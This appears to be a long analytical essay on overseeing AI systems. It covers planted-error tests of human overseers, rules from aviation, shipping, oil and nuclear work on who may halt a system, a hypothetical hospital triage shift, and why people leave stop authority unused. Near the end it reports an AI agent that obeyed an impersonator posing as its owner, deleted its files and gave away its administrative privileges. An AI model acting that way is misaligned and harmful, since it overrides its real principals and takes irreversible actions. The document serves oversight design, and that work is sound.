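A test of an overseer needs correct cases as well as planted errors. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes for a baggage screener, who can catch a threat, miss one, clear a harmless bag or stop a harmless bag. A screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score on a test that contained only threats, but would be useless at the job.

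If an overseer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 70 per cent, but luck plays a large part with so few cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 48 to 85 per cent.

That is enough to reject some claims, such as a deployer's assumption that its overseer catches nine errors in ten. An overseer that good would score 14 or lower only about once in 90 such tests. The system imagined earlier makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours. An overseer who catches 70 per cent of those errors lets one through about every 3,300 hours, compared with every 10,000 hours for an overseer who catches 90 per cent.

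The score can't justify dismissing her, or ranking her below a colleague who caught 16. It also can't show whether she is fit tonight, since collecting 20 cases at one per shift takes a month. If a company gave the same test to 50 overseers who all had a true rate of 70 per cent, two or three would probably score 50 per cent or less by chance, and a rule that punished low monthly scores would punish them even though they were no worse than the rest. With 140 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 63 to 76 per cent. One overseer would need most of a year to complete 200 cases. A team of ten could do it in a month, but the result would be an average for the team.

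Planting more errors won't help if they are unrealistic or too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. An overseer may learn to spot the planted errors and go on missing real ones. The score also depends largely on how difficult the planted errors are. Dissanayake's participants fixed the defect 8 per cent of the time in one task and 75 per cent in another. A company could get good scores by planting easy errors, so the person who chooses them should not be someone who benefits from high scores.

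Planting errors to test overseers can change the behaviour being tested. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their results, though practice may explain some of the improvement. They fixed 12 of 24 defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That last figure comes from six people and may not replicate. If it does, a planted error makes an overseer more alert for the next item but not for much longer, so a deployer should vary the gaps between planted errors and avoid scoring only the items that follow one.

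### How often people catch AI agents' errors

Dissanayake's figures imply that participants caught and fixed 39 per cent of the defects. Most were intermediate programmers with no stake in the code, and one said the tasks felt unimportant, so professional overseers might do better. Skill seemed to matter, since beginners fixed 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

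Experts did not do much better in *EduPanel* (2026), which describes a system of three AI agents that scores videos of teaching. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that put a score off by two points and 55 per cent of those that put it off by four. They didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They changed their own ratings after seeing 21 per cent of the outputs with a planted error, hardly more than the 17 per cent for correct outputs.

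Natural errors are a more realistic test than planted ones, but nobody can count the ones that everyone missed. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three experiments run by a human and several AI agents. The human detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of the agents. These figures aren't comparable with the better-looking results from planted errors, because other agents were also catching errors and may have caught some before the human could. The human tended to contribute a sense of whether the results were physically plausible, which the agents lacked.

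Most of this work concerns finished outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors and that people have to supervise it as it runs. If so, deployers should also plant errors during a task, while an overseer could still stop the agent. This is harder to score because someone has to decide whether a vague objection counts as catching an error. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which gave machine-learning researchers an AI-written paper with inserted errors to review, needed a separate set of rules for matching the reviewers' comments to the errors.

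### What employers may monitor

Overseers have good reason to object to a camera on their face for eight hours a day. It records far more than their fitness to work, and an employer could use the recordings to discipline them for other things. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, don't count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, and give the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. Detecting an obvious movement, such as a turn of the head, doesn't count either unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

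So a camera that warns a safety driver whose eyes have closed appears to fall outside the ban. A program that inferred from an overseer's face that she was frustrated with her job would be much harder to justify, and the employer would have to show that it served safety. Boredom is less clear because it matters for oversight but is closer to an emotion than to a physical state. A deployer would do better to measure where people look than to guess whether they are bored. Data protection law applies whether or not the ban does.

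Even monitoring that the safety exception allows may not be worthwhile. Dissanayake and colleagues found nothing in heart rate or breathing that revealed a missed defect, so on present evidence an employer who collected such data to judge how well people check code would be intruding for no benefit. A camera that sounds an alert immediately and deletes the images intrudes less than one that stores them. It would also have done more good in Tempe than Uber's unwatched recordings.

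Testing overseers with planted errors requires no data about their bodies, but it deceives them and records how each one performs. The deception is easier to defend if overseers know that some cases are planted, as baggage screeners do. The record is a greater worry, partly because the AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, which brings further duties. An employer that keeps scores to improve oversight may also be tempted later to use them to decide whom to lay off. With 20 cases per person, many of those decisions would be due to chance.

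## Who inside an organisation should hold the authority

Finding out that an overseer is unfit helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. US law assigns that authority in at least six ways for pilots, ships' captains, oil workers and others whose lapses can kill people. Some rules rely on the unfit person to step down, while others let a colleague, any worker or a designated official step in.

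### The overseer steps down

US airline pilots must state before each flight that they are fit for duty, meaning mentally and physically able to work "at the highest degree of safety" (14 CFR 117.5). *Fitness for Duty* (2012), the FAA's guidance on this rule, says that if a pilot reports being too tired to carry on, the airline may not let the pilot continue and must find a fit replacement. A manager who thinks the pilot is exaggerating can't overrule them.

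The rule doesn't define "too tired". The FAA's legal letter *Request for Legal Interpretation of § 117.5(d) Fitness for Duty Affirmation* describes a test that pilots apply to themselves. They consider how long and difficult the flight is, how long they have been awake and how they usually react to fatigue, so two pilots with identical schedules may rightly give different answers. They must keep reassessing as the duty goes on. The letter considers a pilot on an evening flight from Chicago to London who would stay fit if he slept for two hours in his rest break on board, but would be unsafe for the last hour if he didn't. In 2015 the FAA had said that such a pilot could not declare himself fit. In the letter, it decided that he could count on sleep he reasonably expected to get, unless he had repeatedly failed to sleep on that route.

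Like any self-declaration, this one fails when pilots don't notice they are unfit or won't admit it. The FAA encourages colleagues to tell the airline about a pilot who looks exhausted, but doesn't require them to.

### A colleague steps in

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 46* (section 8101), a ship's officers can replace its master, or captain, without the master's consent. If the two next most senior licensed officers reasonably believe that the master is both under the influence of alcohol or a dangerous drug and incapable of commanding, the next most senior master, mate or operator must temporarily take command. That officer must immediately enter the details in the ship's log, report them to the government by the fastest means available, and send a written report within 12 hours of reaching the next port.

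Congress added this narrow provision in 1990. It doesn't cover a master who is incapable because of exhaustion or a stroke. An AI deployer shouldn't require colleagues to identify a cause, because an overseer who can't oversee is unfit whatever the reason, and her colleagues can't diagnose her during a shift. The second officer's agreement guards against a mate who simply wants the master's job. An AI overseer who is wrongly relieved loses much less than a master does, so one colleague's reasonable belief may be enough.

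Airlines also involve two people, but to opposite effect, since a flight needs both to approve it and only one to stop it. A dispatcher is an airline employee on the ground who plans a flight with the captain and follows its progress. According to the eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the two may sign the document that releases a flight only if both believe it can be made safely. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the dispatcher responsible for cancelling or replanning a domestic flight if either of them thinks it can't operate safely as planned.

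It makes a large difference whether either of two colleagues can remove an AI system's overseer alone or both must agree. Suppose each colleague would notice 70 per cent of the time when she is unfit, and would wrongly think her unfit in 2 per cent of the shifts when she is fit. If either may remove her and they judge independently, they will remove her in 91 per cent of the shifts when she is unfit and about 4 per cent of those when she is fit. If both must agree, the figures fall to 49 per cent and 0.04 per cent. People who work together seldom judge independently, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, a deployer that requires two signatures for a halt should expect to miss many of the cases where a halt is needed.

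Requiring two signatures also protects less when both people feel the same pressure. The captain and the dispatcher both work for the airline. The FAA's *AC 120-101 CHG 1* records that the NTSB wanted airlines to stop suggesting that pilots continue a flight to stay on schedule. The NTSB evidently didn't think shared responsibility was enough protection.

### Anyone may stop the work

US offshore oil rules spread the authority most widely. The eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (text current to August 2026) requires companies to let everyone on a facility, including contractors, stop work or decline a task without fear of reprisal when there is "imminent risk or danger". The term covers any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey immediately, and the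 person in charge of the job makes sure the work stops in an orderly way.

Nobody can overrule the worker before the work stops. Afterwards, a person with "ultimate work authority" decides whether the danger exists, and any decision to resume must be recorded in writing. The company must name this person, and everyone on the facility must always know who it is, including when the role changes hands. If several facilities are working together, one person must hold the authority over all of them. AI deployers could use a similar rule when one team's agent gives instructions to another team's, since a manager who can stop only the first agent may leave the second running.

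The offshore rule's requirement of imminent danger makes it less suited to cases where the overseer is unfit. A worker who finds the person overseeing an AI system asleep may hesitate to call the danger imminent while the system is working normally. A deployer can avoid disputes over imminence by making the overseer's unfitness a separate ground for stopping the system.

Giving everyone the authority also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez recounts how, in February 2026, a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Every rider was allowed to press the button, but none of them was responsible for doing so. A deployer that lets everyone stop its system should also make one person responsible for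 stopping it.

California's rule for oil refineries, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, gives workers less power. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. But to get a whole unit shut down, they can only recommend it to the "operator in charge", the qualified worker responsible for that unit. The operator in charge may shut down part or all of the unit because of a safety hazard, even one that isn't imminent. The employer must document both shutdowns and recommendations, so even a warning the operator ignored should leave a record.

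The restriction probably exists because stopping a refinery takes skill. Perez treats process plants as systems that have to shut down in sequence, unlike an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button. The more harm a clumsy shutdown can do, the stronger the case for letting only people who know the system stop it.

People who can only make recommendations depend on someone else to act on them. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), a proposal to amend the state's refinery safety rule, would add that employers don't have to accept the recommendations or findings of employee representatives. If an AI deployer copies the refinery arrangement, someone on every shift must be able to order a halt.

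### An official withdraws the person's authorisation

The US armed forces decide in advance who is reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015), only people who demonstrate reliability are certified, and they are evaluated for as long as they hold the certification. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a certifying official reviews each candidate's security investigation, health and personnel records and qualifications, and then interviews them. Everyone selected is subject to drug testing and must be observed frequently by the official and others. People in some posts may also have to take random polygraph tests. An older U.S. Air Force instruction requires certifying officials to order the removal of anyone whose reliability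 is questionable.

Doubt about someone's fitness is enough to remove them from work with nuclear weapons, whereas a ship's officers need a reasonable belief that their captain is drunk and incapable. That low threshold makes sense there, but few AI deployments would justify polygraphs or a search through health records. A deployer could still usefully adopt a lighter version by keeping a list of people authorised to oversee each system and naming one manager who can take someone off it, for instance for missing too many of 200 planted errors.

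### How the arrangements compare

The comparison below is inferred from the wording of the rules rather than from accident rates, which would be hard to compare across such different industries.

| Who acts | Speed | Knowledge needed | Independence from production pressure | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer steps down (pilots) | Immediate, if they notice | Their own condition | High once they report, because the airline can't refuse | Low, but they may stay on when unfit |
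| The next in rank takes over (ships) | Minutes | Signs of drink or drugs, and of incapacity | Moderate, since the officers serve under the captain | Moderate, reduced by needing two officers |
| Either of two people can stop it (airlines) | Best before departure | The planned flight and its hazards | Moderate, since both work for the airline | Low, but one may defer to the other |
| Anyone stops the work (offshore oil) | Immediate | Enough to recognise danger | High for stopping, lower for resuming | High, though a named person can end a needless stop |
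| Anyone recommends, one person orders (refineries) | One conversation | The person who orders must know the process | Depends on that person | Low, but they may ignore good warnings |
| An official removes the person (nuclear weapons) | Usually slow | Records, interviews and long observation | Depends on whom the official answers to | High, because the official sees private information |

Most deployers will need more than one of these powers. An overseer can step down at the first sign of trouble, but someone else has to be able to relieve her if she doesn't notice it, and neither power helps if she was the wrong person to appoint.

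How widely an organisation should share the power to halt an AI system depends mainly on how much harm a needless halt would do. If the system drafts marketing emails, any employee could switch it off for an hour with little harm. If it controls a chemical process or sorts emergency patients, a needless halt can hurt people, and the refinery arrangement looks better. A deployer can reduce this harm by preparing a good manual substitute, and can then trust more people with the power to halt the system.

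### Naming someone, and keeping them away from the product team

Many organisations may not have decided who has the authority to stop an AI system. In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), Adobe's head of AI and data governance argues that most people in large companies can't say who is responsible for shutting down a harmful AI model. Ethics officers and governance councils can usually raise concerns and make recommendations, but the decision to shut a model down tends to belong to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets.

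Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, makes a similar complaint about US federal agencies in *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, an April 2026 Nextgov commentary. He wants each agency to name someone who can halt a system, or narrow its use, without first going through legal, procurement, technical and managerial reviews. He also wants records of who approved a system, with what limits, and who chose to keep relying on it. Finally, he wants contracts to give agencies access to a system's logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene, because without these the named person may not be able to do much.

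Neither commentary gives a count of organisations that lack such a person, and the Adobe executive makes a living from the kind of governance the article recommends. Perez offers some broader evidence from about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which he had two language models classify. The analysis found no stop in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. That share probably overstates the problem, since systems stopped before they do harm may never appear in a collection of incidents. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. In the technical cases, naming a responsible person won't help much unless that person has a working way to stop the system.

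Adobe gives each AI system a named owner. Concerns can be escalated to a central steering committee, which reports to the company's trust and security organisation. This arrangement is meant to ensure that the person who can refuse doesn't report to someone who benefits from going ahead. Uber's test programme shows the danger of the opposite design, since its head of operations was also its safety manager.

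The argument is sound, but the article gives no example of a system that Adobe's committee stopped. Separation also has drawbacks. People outside the product team know less about the system and may take longer to recognise a problem. They don't bear the consequences of a halt, so they may order one too readily. A committee also can't meet in the few seconds a safety driver has to act.

Airline captains work for their airlines, but their refusal to fly stands because the law forbids the airline to override it. A deployer can copy this with an internal rule that no manager may reverse a halt during the shift in which it happens. People close to the system would then make the urgent decision to halt it, and people outside the product team would make slower decisions, such as whether to keep it off or whether its overseers have too much to do. Independence from the product team matters more for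 the slower decisions because commercial pressure has more time to influence them.

### When removing the person is enough

Relieving an unfit overseer is sometimes enough. In 2006 the US Coast Guard investigated the captain of the cruise ship *Mercury* for operating it under the influence of alcohol. The owner, Celebrity Cruises, removed him and the ship sailed safely with a qualified relief captain, according to Marine Link's *Coast Guard Investigates Captain for Intoxication* (2006). This worked because nothing was wrong with the ship and the new captain was sober.

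Having capable people nearby isn't enough unless the organisation has already authorised one of them to take over. The FAA's *Request for Legal Interpretation of § 117.5(c)* (2019) considers a captain on a 14-hour flight who can't sleep during the last break and becomes too tired to continue. The destination is an hour or two away. Three rested first officers on board are qualified to fly that type of aircraft, but the airline has designated only one captain. The FAA concluded that a captain who can't safely reach the destination must declare an emergency and land at the nearest suitable place. If the airline had designated a second captain before take-off, the flight could have continued.

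The ruling gives airlines a reason to decide before departure, when they have time to choose well, who will take over. It may seem wasteful, since three people on board could have flown the aircraft. By the same logic, a deployer has no relief overseer unless it has authorised one, even if a dozen capable people are in the building.

Shipping law is more lenient about the rest of the crew. A ship normally may not operate without the full crew listed on its certificate. If it loses someone through no fault of the owner or the master, the master must hire a replacement of at least the same grade, if one is available. Otherwise, the ship may still proceed if the master finds the remaining crew sufficient, but the master must report the shortage in writing within 12 hours of arrival. The company in the earlier example needed seven overseers, each able to check 45 AI actions an hour, to cover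 300. If one goes home ill, the other six can check 270, so the company must slow its agents by a tenth but doesn't have to halt them.

A deployer with only one overseer can't slow down in this way, so its system has to stop unless a fit and authorised replacement arrives before the system next needs watching. The system also has to stop if the workload is too much for anyone. Replacing an unfit overseer doesn't undo what she has already approved, so someone must review her recent decisions and correct those that can still do harm.

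### A night shift in a hospital

In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI system reads each new patient's symptoms and vital signs and proposes how urgently a doctor should see them. Between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. a single nurse oversees it and confirms or changes every proposal. About eight patients arrive each hour. A charge nurse runs the department and a senior doctor is on duty. A second nurse authorised to oversee the system is on call at home, 40 minutes away. The hospital could assign the authority as follows.

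| Decision | Who may make it | On what grounds | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step down | The overseer | She doubts that she can do the job | Nobody |
| Raise a concern | Anyone in the department | Any sign that she is unfit | Nobody, and the charge nurse must log it |
| Relieve the overseer | The charge nurse or the senior doctor, acting alone | A reasonable belief that she can't do the job, whatever the cause | Nobody during that shift |
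| Halt the system | The overseer, the charge nurse or the senior doctor, acting alone | No fit and authorised overseer is watching it, or its proposals look dangerous | Nobody during that shift |

The charge nurse is responsible for noticing when the overseer is unfit. Every two hours she talks to the overseer and looks at a few recent decisions. At 3 a.m. she finds that the overseer has been approving proposals within a few seconds and can't explain why the latest patient should wait. The charge nurse doesn't need to know whether the overseer is ill or exhausted before acting. She relieves the overseer, calls the second nurse and halts the system.

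Receptionists and porters can raise a concern but can't halt the system, because a halt slows the assessment of every new patient and they can't judge whether a concern justifies that delay. Any doctor or nurse may, however, disregard the system's proposal for a patient in front of them. These limits follow the refinery rule. Unlike a ship, the hospital doesn't require two people to agree, because if the charge nurse is wrong, the person sent home for a night suffers only a small injustice.

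Sixteen patients have arrived since the charge nurse last checked on the overseer. If the system rates one patient in 50 as less urgent than they are, and the overseer caught none of these errors, there is about a 28 per cent chance that at least one of the 16 was rated too low. The charge nurse therefore has someone reassess those who are still waiting. Reassessing all 16 would take 48 minutes, at three minutes each. If she checked on the overseer every hour, only eight patients would have arrived since the last check.

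The charge nurse immediately tells the doctors, so that they stop relying on the ratings, and then tells the manager responsible for the hospital that night. She logs what she sees and does as events happen, as a ship's officer must. By the end of the shift, she sends a written report to the hospital's patient-safety lead, who doesn't answer to the emergency department or the team that introduced the system. The supplier needs to be told only if the system itself may have made a mistake.

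For the 40 minutes until the second nurse arrives, the senior doctor sorts new patients by hand. If the second nurse doesn't answer her phone, the system stays off. The night manager can send more staff or ask the ambulance service to take patients elsewhere, but can't order the system back on without an overseer. The charge nurse shouldn't watch the system herself between her other tasks. She could take over if the hospital had authorised her as an overseer beforehand and somebody else ran the department, just as a second captain can take over only if the airline has designated one.

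This plan could do more harm than good if the system working alone is safer than a hurried doctor. About five patients arrive in 40 minutes, so if the doctor underrates one patient in 20, the expected number of errors is 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the unwatched system. The pattern of errors also matters, since a faulty system may underrate every patient with a particular symptom, while a doctor's mistakes are likely to be more varied. The hospital should still measure both error rates before it writes the rule, and the patient-safety lead should decide what follows from the result, because a charge nurse can't work it out at 3 a.m. with a full waiting room.

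## Why people do not use the authority they have, and what helps

The charge nurse in the hospital example relieved an unfit colleague as soon as she had grounds to. Real people with that kind of authority often don't use it, even when the rule is clear and following it would take only a few minutes.

### Pilots who land when they should go around

An approach to a runway is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high, off course or not yet set up for landing. Airlines set numerical limits for this. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation* (Kaya, Stallard and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline whose Airbus crews must be no more than 10 knots above or 5 knots below their target speed at 500 feet. A crew outside the limits should go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again.

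Flight crews almost never abandon a landing when the approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017) report in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, written for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, that about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Up to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable. At that upper limit, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches should end in a go-around, and about 12 do.

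Not all the other 388 landings are reckless. Going around can be dangerous too, and pilots reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis also accept that the usual criteria may require go-arounds from approaches that carry very little risk. But crews also land from the most dangerous unstable approaches. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists an unstable approach as a contributing factor in 26 per cent of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020.

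To find out why crews carry on, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about either an unstable approach they had continued or a go-around they had made. About half the pilots had done both in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly chose which one each of them recalled, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to reflect different types of pilot. Pilots recalling a landing rated the risk at 2.4 out of 6, and those recalling a go-around rated it at 4.2. Some of that gap may be hindsight, since a pilot who landed safely has reason to remember less danger. Pilots who landed were also more likely to feel pressure from the rest of the crew to land, and many thought their company's criteria were unrealistic.

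Managers did little to change this. Fewer than half the pilots said their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach. But a couple of airlines told the researchers, off the record, that their crews went around nearly every time they should. If that is true, the 3 per cent figure is due more to how airlines manage the rule than to any fixed limit on what pilots will do.

### The stop button on the escalator

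The riders who passed the trapped man near Boston in February 2026 had no captain to defer to and no schedule to keep. Perez notes that two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, and that the first call for help came after about 20 minutes. So at least some wanted to help, but none reached for the button.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator themselves. At the end of July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the rider ahead of her pressed the stop button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

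Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign worked. People may have learned as much from news of the first death as from the posters, and the second victim had someone right in front of her. Still, reminding people takes little effort. An employee who last heard about the halt control in her induction training may phone a manager instead of pressing it when she finds the overseer asleep, much as the riders pulled at the man's body. A deployer can have its staff practise pressing the control.

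### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents helps show how much of the problem is unused authority. His cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the cases independently of each other. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the other 1,213, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

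| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 241 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because the legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| No stop, because the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents. In 340 of these, about a third, somebody could have used an existing switch or legal power and didn't. In the other 632, the system could have been stopped, but part of what was needed to do so was missing, so teaching people to be bolder would not have been enough. One of Perez's examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts went on using it in bail and sentencing decisions after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution was responsible for withdrawing it.

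Built-in cutoffs accounted for only 32 of the 241 cases in which a system stopped. Companies withdrew 76 systems, and regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the rest.

The pattern reverses for the systems most likely to have someone watching them as they run. Among incidents with a missing element, that element was legal in 92 per cent of economic harm cases but only 20 per cent of physical harm cases. The figure was 14 per cent for agentic systems, which Perez defines broadly enough to include self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The reversal is based on few incidents, 64 of physical harm and 35 involving agentic systems, and Perez hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

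The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of the incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. In 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, the models disagreed about whether the stop was unused or missing. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez classed the stop as unused, so the figure of 340 may be too high. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

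The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases were excluded, about two-thirds of the remaining gaps would still be legal gaps. If all 249 were instead counted as technical gaps, on the grounds that no one can reliably screen out such content, the legal share would fall from 80 per cent to 41 per cent.

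The categories Perez describes don't record whether a system had an overseer or whether that overseer was fit. He counts the Tempe crash as a stopped incident because Uber suspended its testing afterwards, and the driver's phone doesn't affect that classification. So the study can't show how many of the 340 stops went unused because the person who should have acted was asleep, overloaded or looking elsewhere.

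### Why people hold back

People may not realise how much rank affects whether they speak up. Pilots who had landed from an unstable approach were more likely than pilots who had gone around to have felt that the cockpit's authority structure inhibited them from calling for a go-around. Yet those who had landed rated their general willingness to challenge a colleague at 4.96 out of 6, almost the same as the other group. A deployer therefore learns little by asking its staff whether they would speak up.

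Production pressure may also work less directly than expected. Pilots in both groups said company pressure had hardly influenced them. Pilots who landed reported somewhat more influence from peer pressure than those who went around, though neither group rated it highly. If these reports are right, staff may feel that good colleagues don't interrupt the work even when the company never orders anyone to keep a system running. However, people are poor judges of what influences them and may be reluctant to blame an employer.

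Doubt about the evidence can be deadly when a harmless explanation is easy to find. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signalled high pressure inside a building. Perez recounts how the staff attributed the alarms to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers. A colleague who notices an overseer staring blankly at her screen can also find a harmless explanation, which will usually be correct.

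Fear of formal punishment doesn't seem to explain the pilots' behaviour, since no more than 7 per cent in any group said their company reprimanded crews for going around. It is a better explanation in workplaces that have punished people for stopping, such as the nuclear plants that fired tired workers for refusing to work.

All four pressures are probably stronger when the problem is a colleague. A pilot who calls for a go-around can point to the airspeed and blame the wind. Someone who relieves an overseer is judging a person she must keep working with, often without an instrument reading to support her. If pilots seldom act on an instrument reading, people are unlikely to act more readily on an impression that a colleague isn't thinking. A deployer can help by giving them facts to cite instead. "You have approved the last ten cases in under five seconds each" is easier to say than "I don't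 think you're fit to do this".

### Scripts, alarms and follow-up

Airlines use set phrases, called callouts, to make pilots share what they see. Blajev and Curtis distinguish conditional calls, which a pilot makes only if something is wrong, from active calls, which a pilot must always make at a given point. If a pilot makes no conditional call, all may be well, or the pilot may have missed the problem or been afraid to mention it. A missing active call means that something is wrong, perhaps that the pilot is incapacitated.

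In the hospital example, the charge nurse's regular check could work as an active call if she asked the overseer to explain the latest decision every time. Because everyone has to answer the same question on every shift, she can ask it without accusing anyone.

Blajev and Curtis also favour repeating and escalating a warning for as long as the problem lasts, because a busy person soon forgets a single remark. Hospitals teach operating-theatre staff a similar script called the two-challenge rule. If someone raises a concern twice and gets no answer, they must take stronger action or go to a superior. In an AI control room, the first challenge might be "You haven't looked at the screen for a minute", the second "Tell me what the system is doing now", and the third "I'm taking over". A junior employee who has rehearsed those words doesn't have to work out how to contradict her boss.

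The evidence that scripts work is weaker than their popularity suggests. In the survey of pilots, 56 per cent of those who went around remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. Prompting may have caused some of those go-arounds, but crews may also have spoken up more when the approach was visibly worse. A deployer could test a script by teaching it to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then having overseers in both halves pretend to be inattentive during exercises. The test would need to measure how long colleagues took to relieve these overseers, rather than how confident the colleagues felt after the course.

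Blajev and Curtis think automated alerts could be the most effective remedy for pilots. Once an alarm has sounded, a first officer can repeat what both pilots have heard instead of setting his judgment against the captain's. An alarm about an overseer should help her colleagues in the same way, provided they haven't learned to ignore it after false alarms.

People also follow a rule more readily if they think it makes sense. An airline might require a go-around whenever an aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Blajev and Curtis would let a crew extend that to ten seconds for a long, dry runway, if everyone agreed before the descent and the company's conditions allowed it. A deployer could similarly let a team adjust, within fixed limits, how long an overseer may look away. The team would have to do this before the shift, because during the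 shift the person asking for more time may be the one who is unfit.

Managers should then follow up the cases in which nobody acted. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set targets for compliance and to look into every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew. Many companies would be more inclined to investigate halts, because halts interrupt the business. But if only halts lead to meetings, employees will learn to avoid halting.

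### Legal protection for the person who stops the work

In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court recognised a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. The regulation behind the case protects workers who refuse to expose themselves to the danger. It would help a safety driver who won't get into a faulty car, but it does little for a hospital employee who halts a program to protect patients, because she isn't in danger herself and she is stopping everyone's work as well as her own.

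The US Federal Railroad Safety Act comes closer. It bars railway companies from punishing employees who refuse in good faith to work when they face a hazardous condition connected with their duties. The Act protects the refusal only if a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no time to remove it in any other way, and the employee has first warned the company where possible. As under the offshore oil rules, an overseer asleep at a system that is working normally may not count as an imminent danger.

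Newer laws protect some AI workers, but mainly when they report problems. California's SB 53 and a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Perez, they bar these companies from retaliating against an employee responsible for safety who warns a superior, the state attorney general or a federal authority that a catastrophic risk poses a specific, serious threat to people's health or safety. Large developers also have to run a channel for anonymous reports inside the company, keep the people who use it informed, and update their directors every quarter. New York's RAISE Act has no comparable provision. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

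An engineer who halts a model and then reports the danger would be protected for the report. Her employer could still discipline her and claim it was for the halt, and the protection Perez describes does not clearly prevent that. The nurse, the safety driver and most other overseers fall outside these two state laws because they don't work for frontier developers. Their colleagues' doubts about a tired overseer will also rarely amount to a catastrophic risk.

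US offshore oil rules are a better model because they protect people from reprisal for the act of stopping work. Until AI law does the same, a deployer can write that protection into its contracts with employees and contractors. The contracts should require the company to prove that a person acted in bad faith before disciplining them for stopping the system.

### Needless and malicious stops

People also stop things for fun, out of spite or by mistake. Greater Anglia, a British train company, counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes per use. Needless stops can injure people too. For example, an escalator that halts abruptly may make its riders fall.

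Hiding a stop control is a bad way to prevent misuse. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. British railways instead changed what the control does. On modern trains, pulling the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where it is safest to stop. This prevents some needless stops but can leave passengers thinking that nobody has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. So if a deployer lets some employees request a halt but not order one, someone has to answer their requests at once.

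An outsider can also impersonate someone with authority over an AI system that takes instructions by message. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to the owner's. A remote halt command therefore needs a check on who sent it. A physical button beside the overseer's desk can work without one, since a colleague who finds her unconscious shouldn't have to remember a password.

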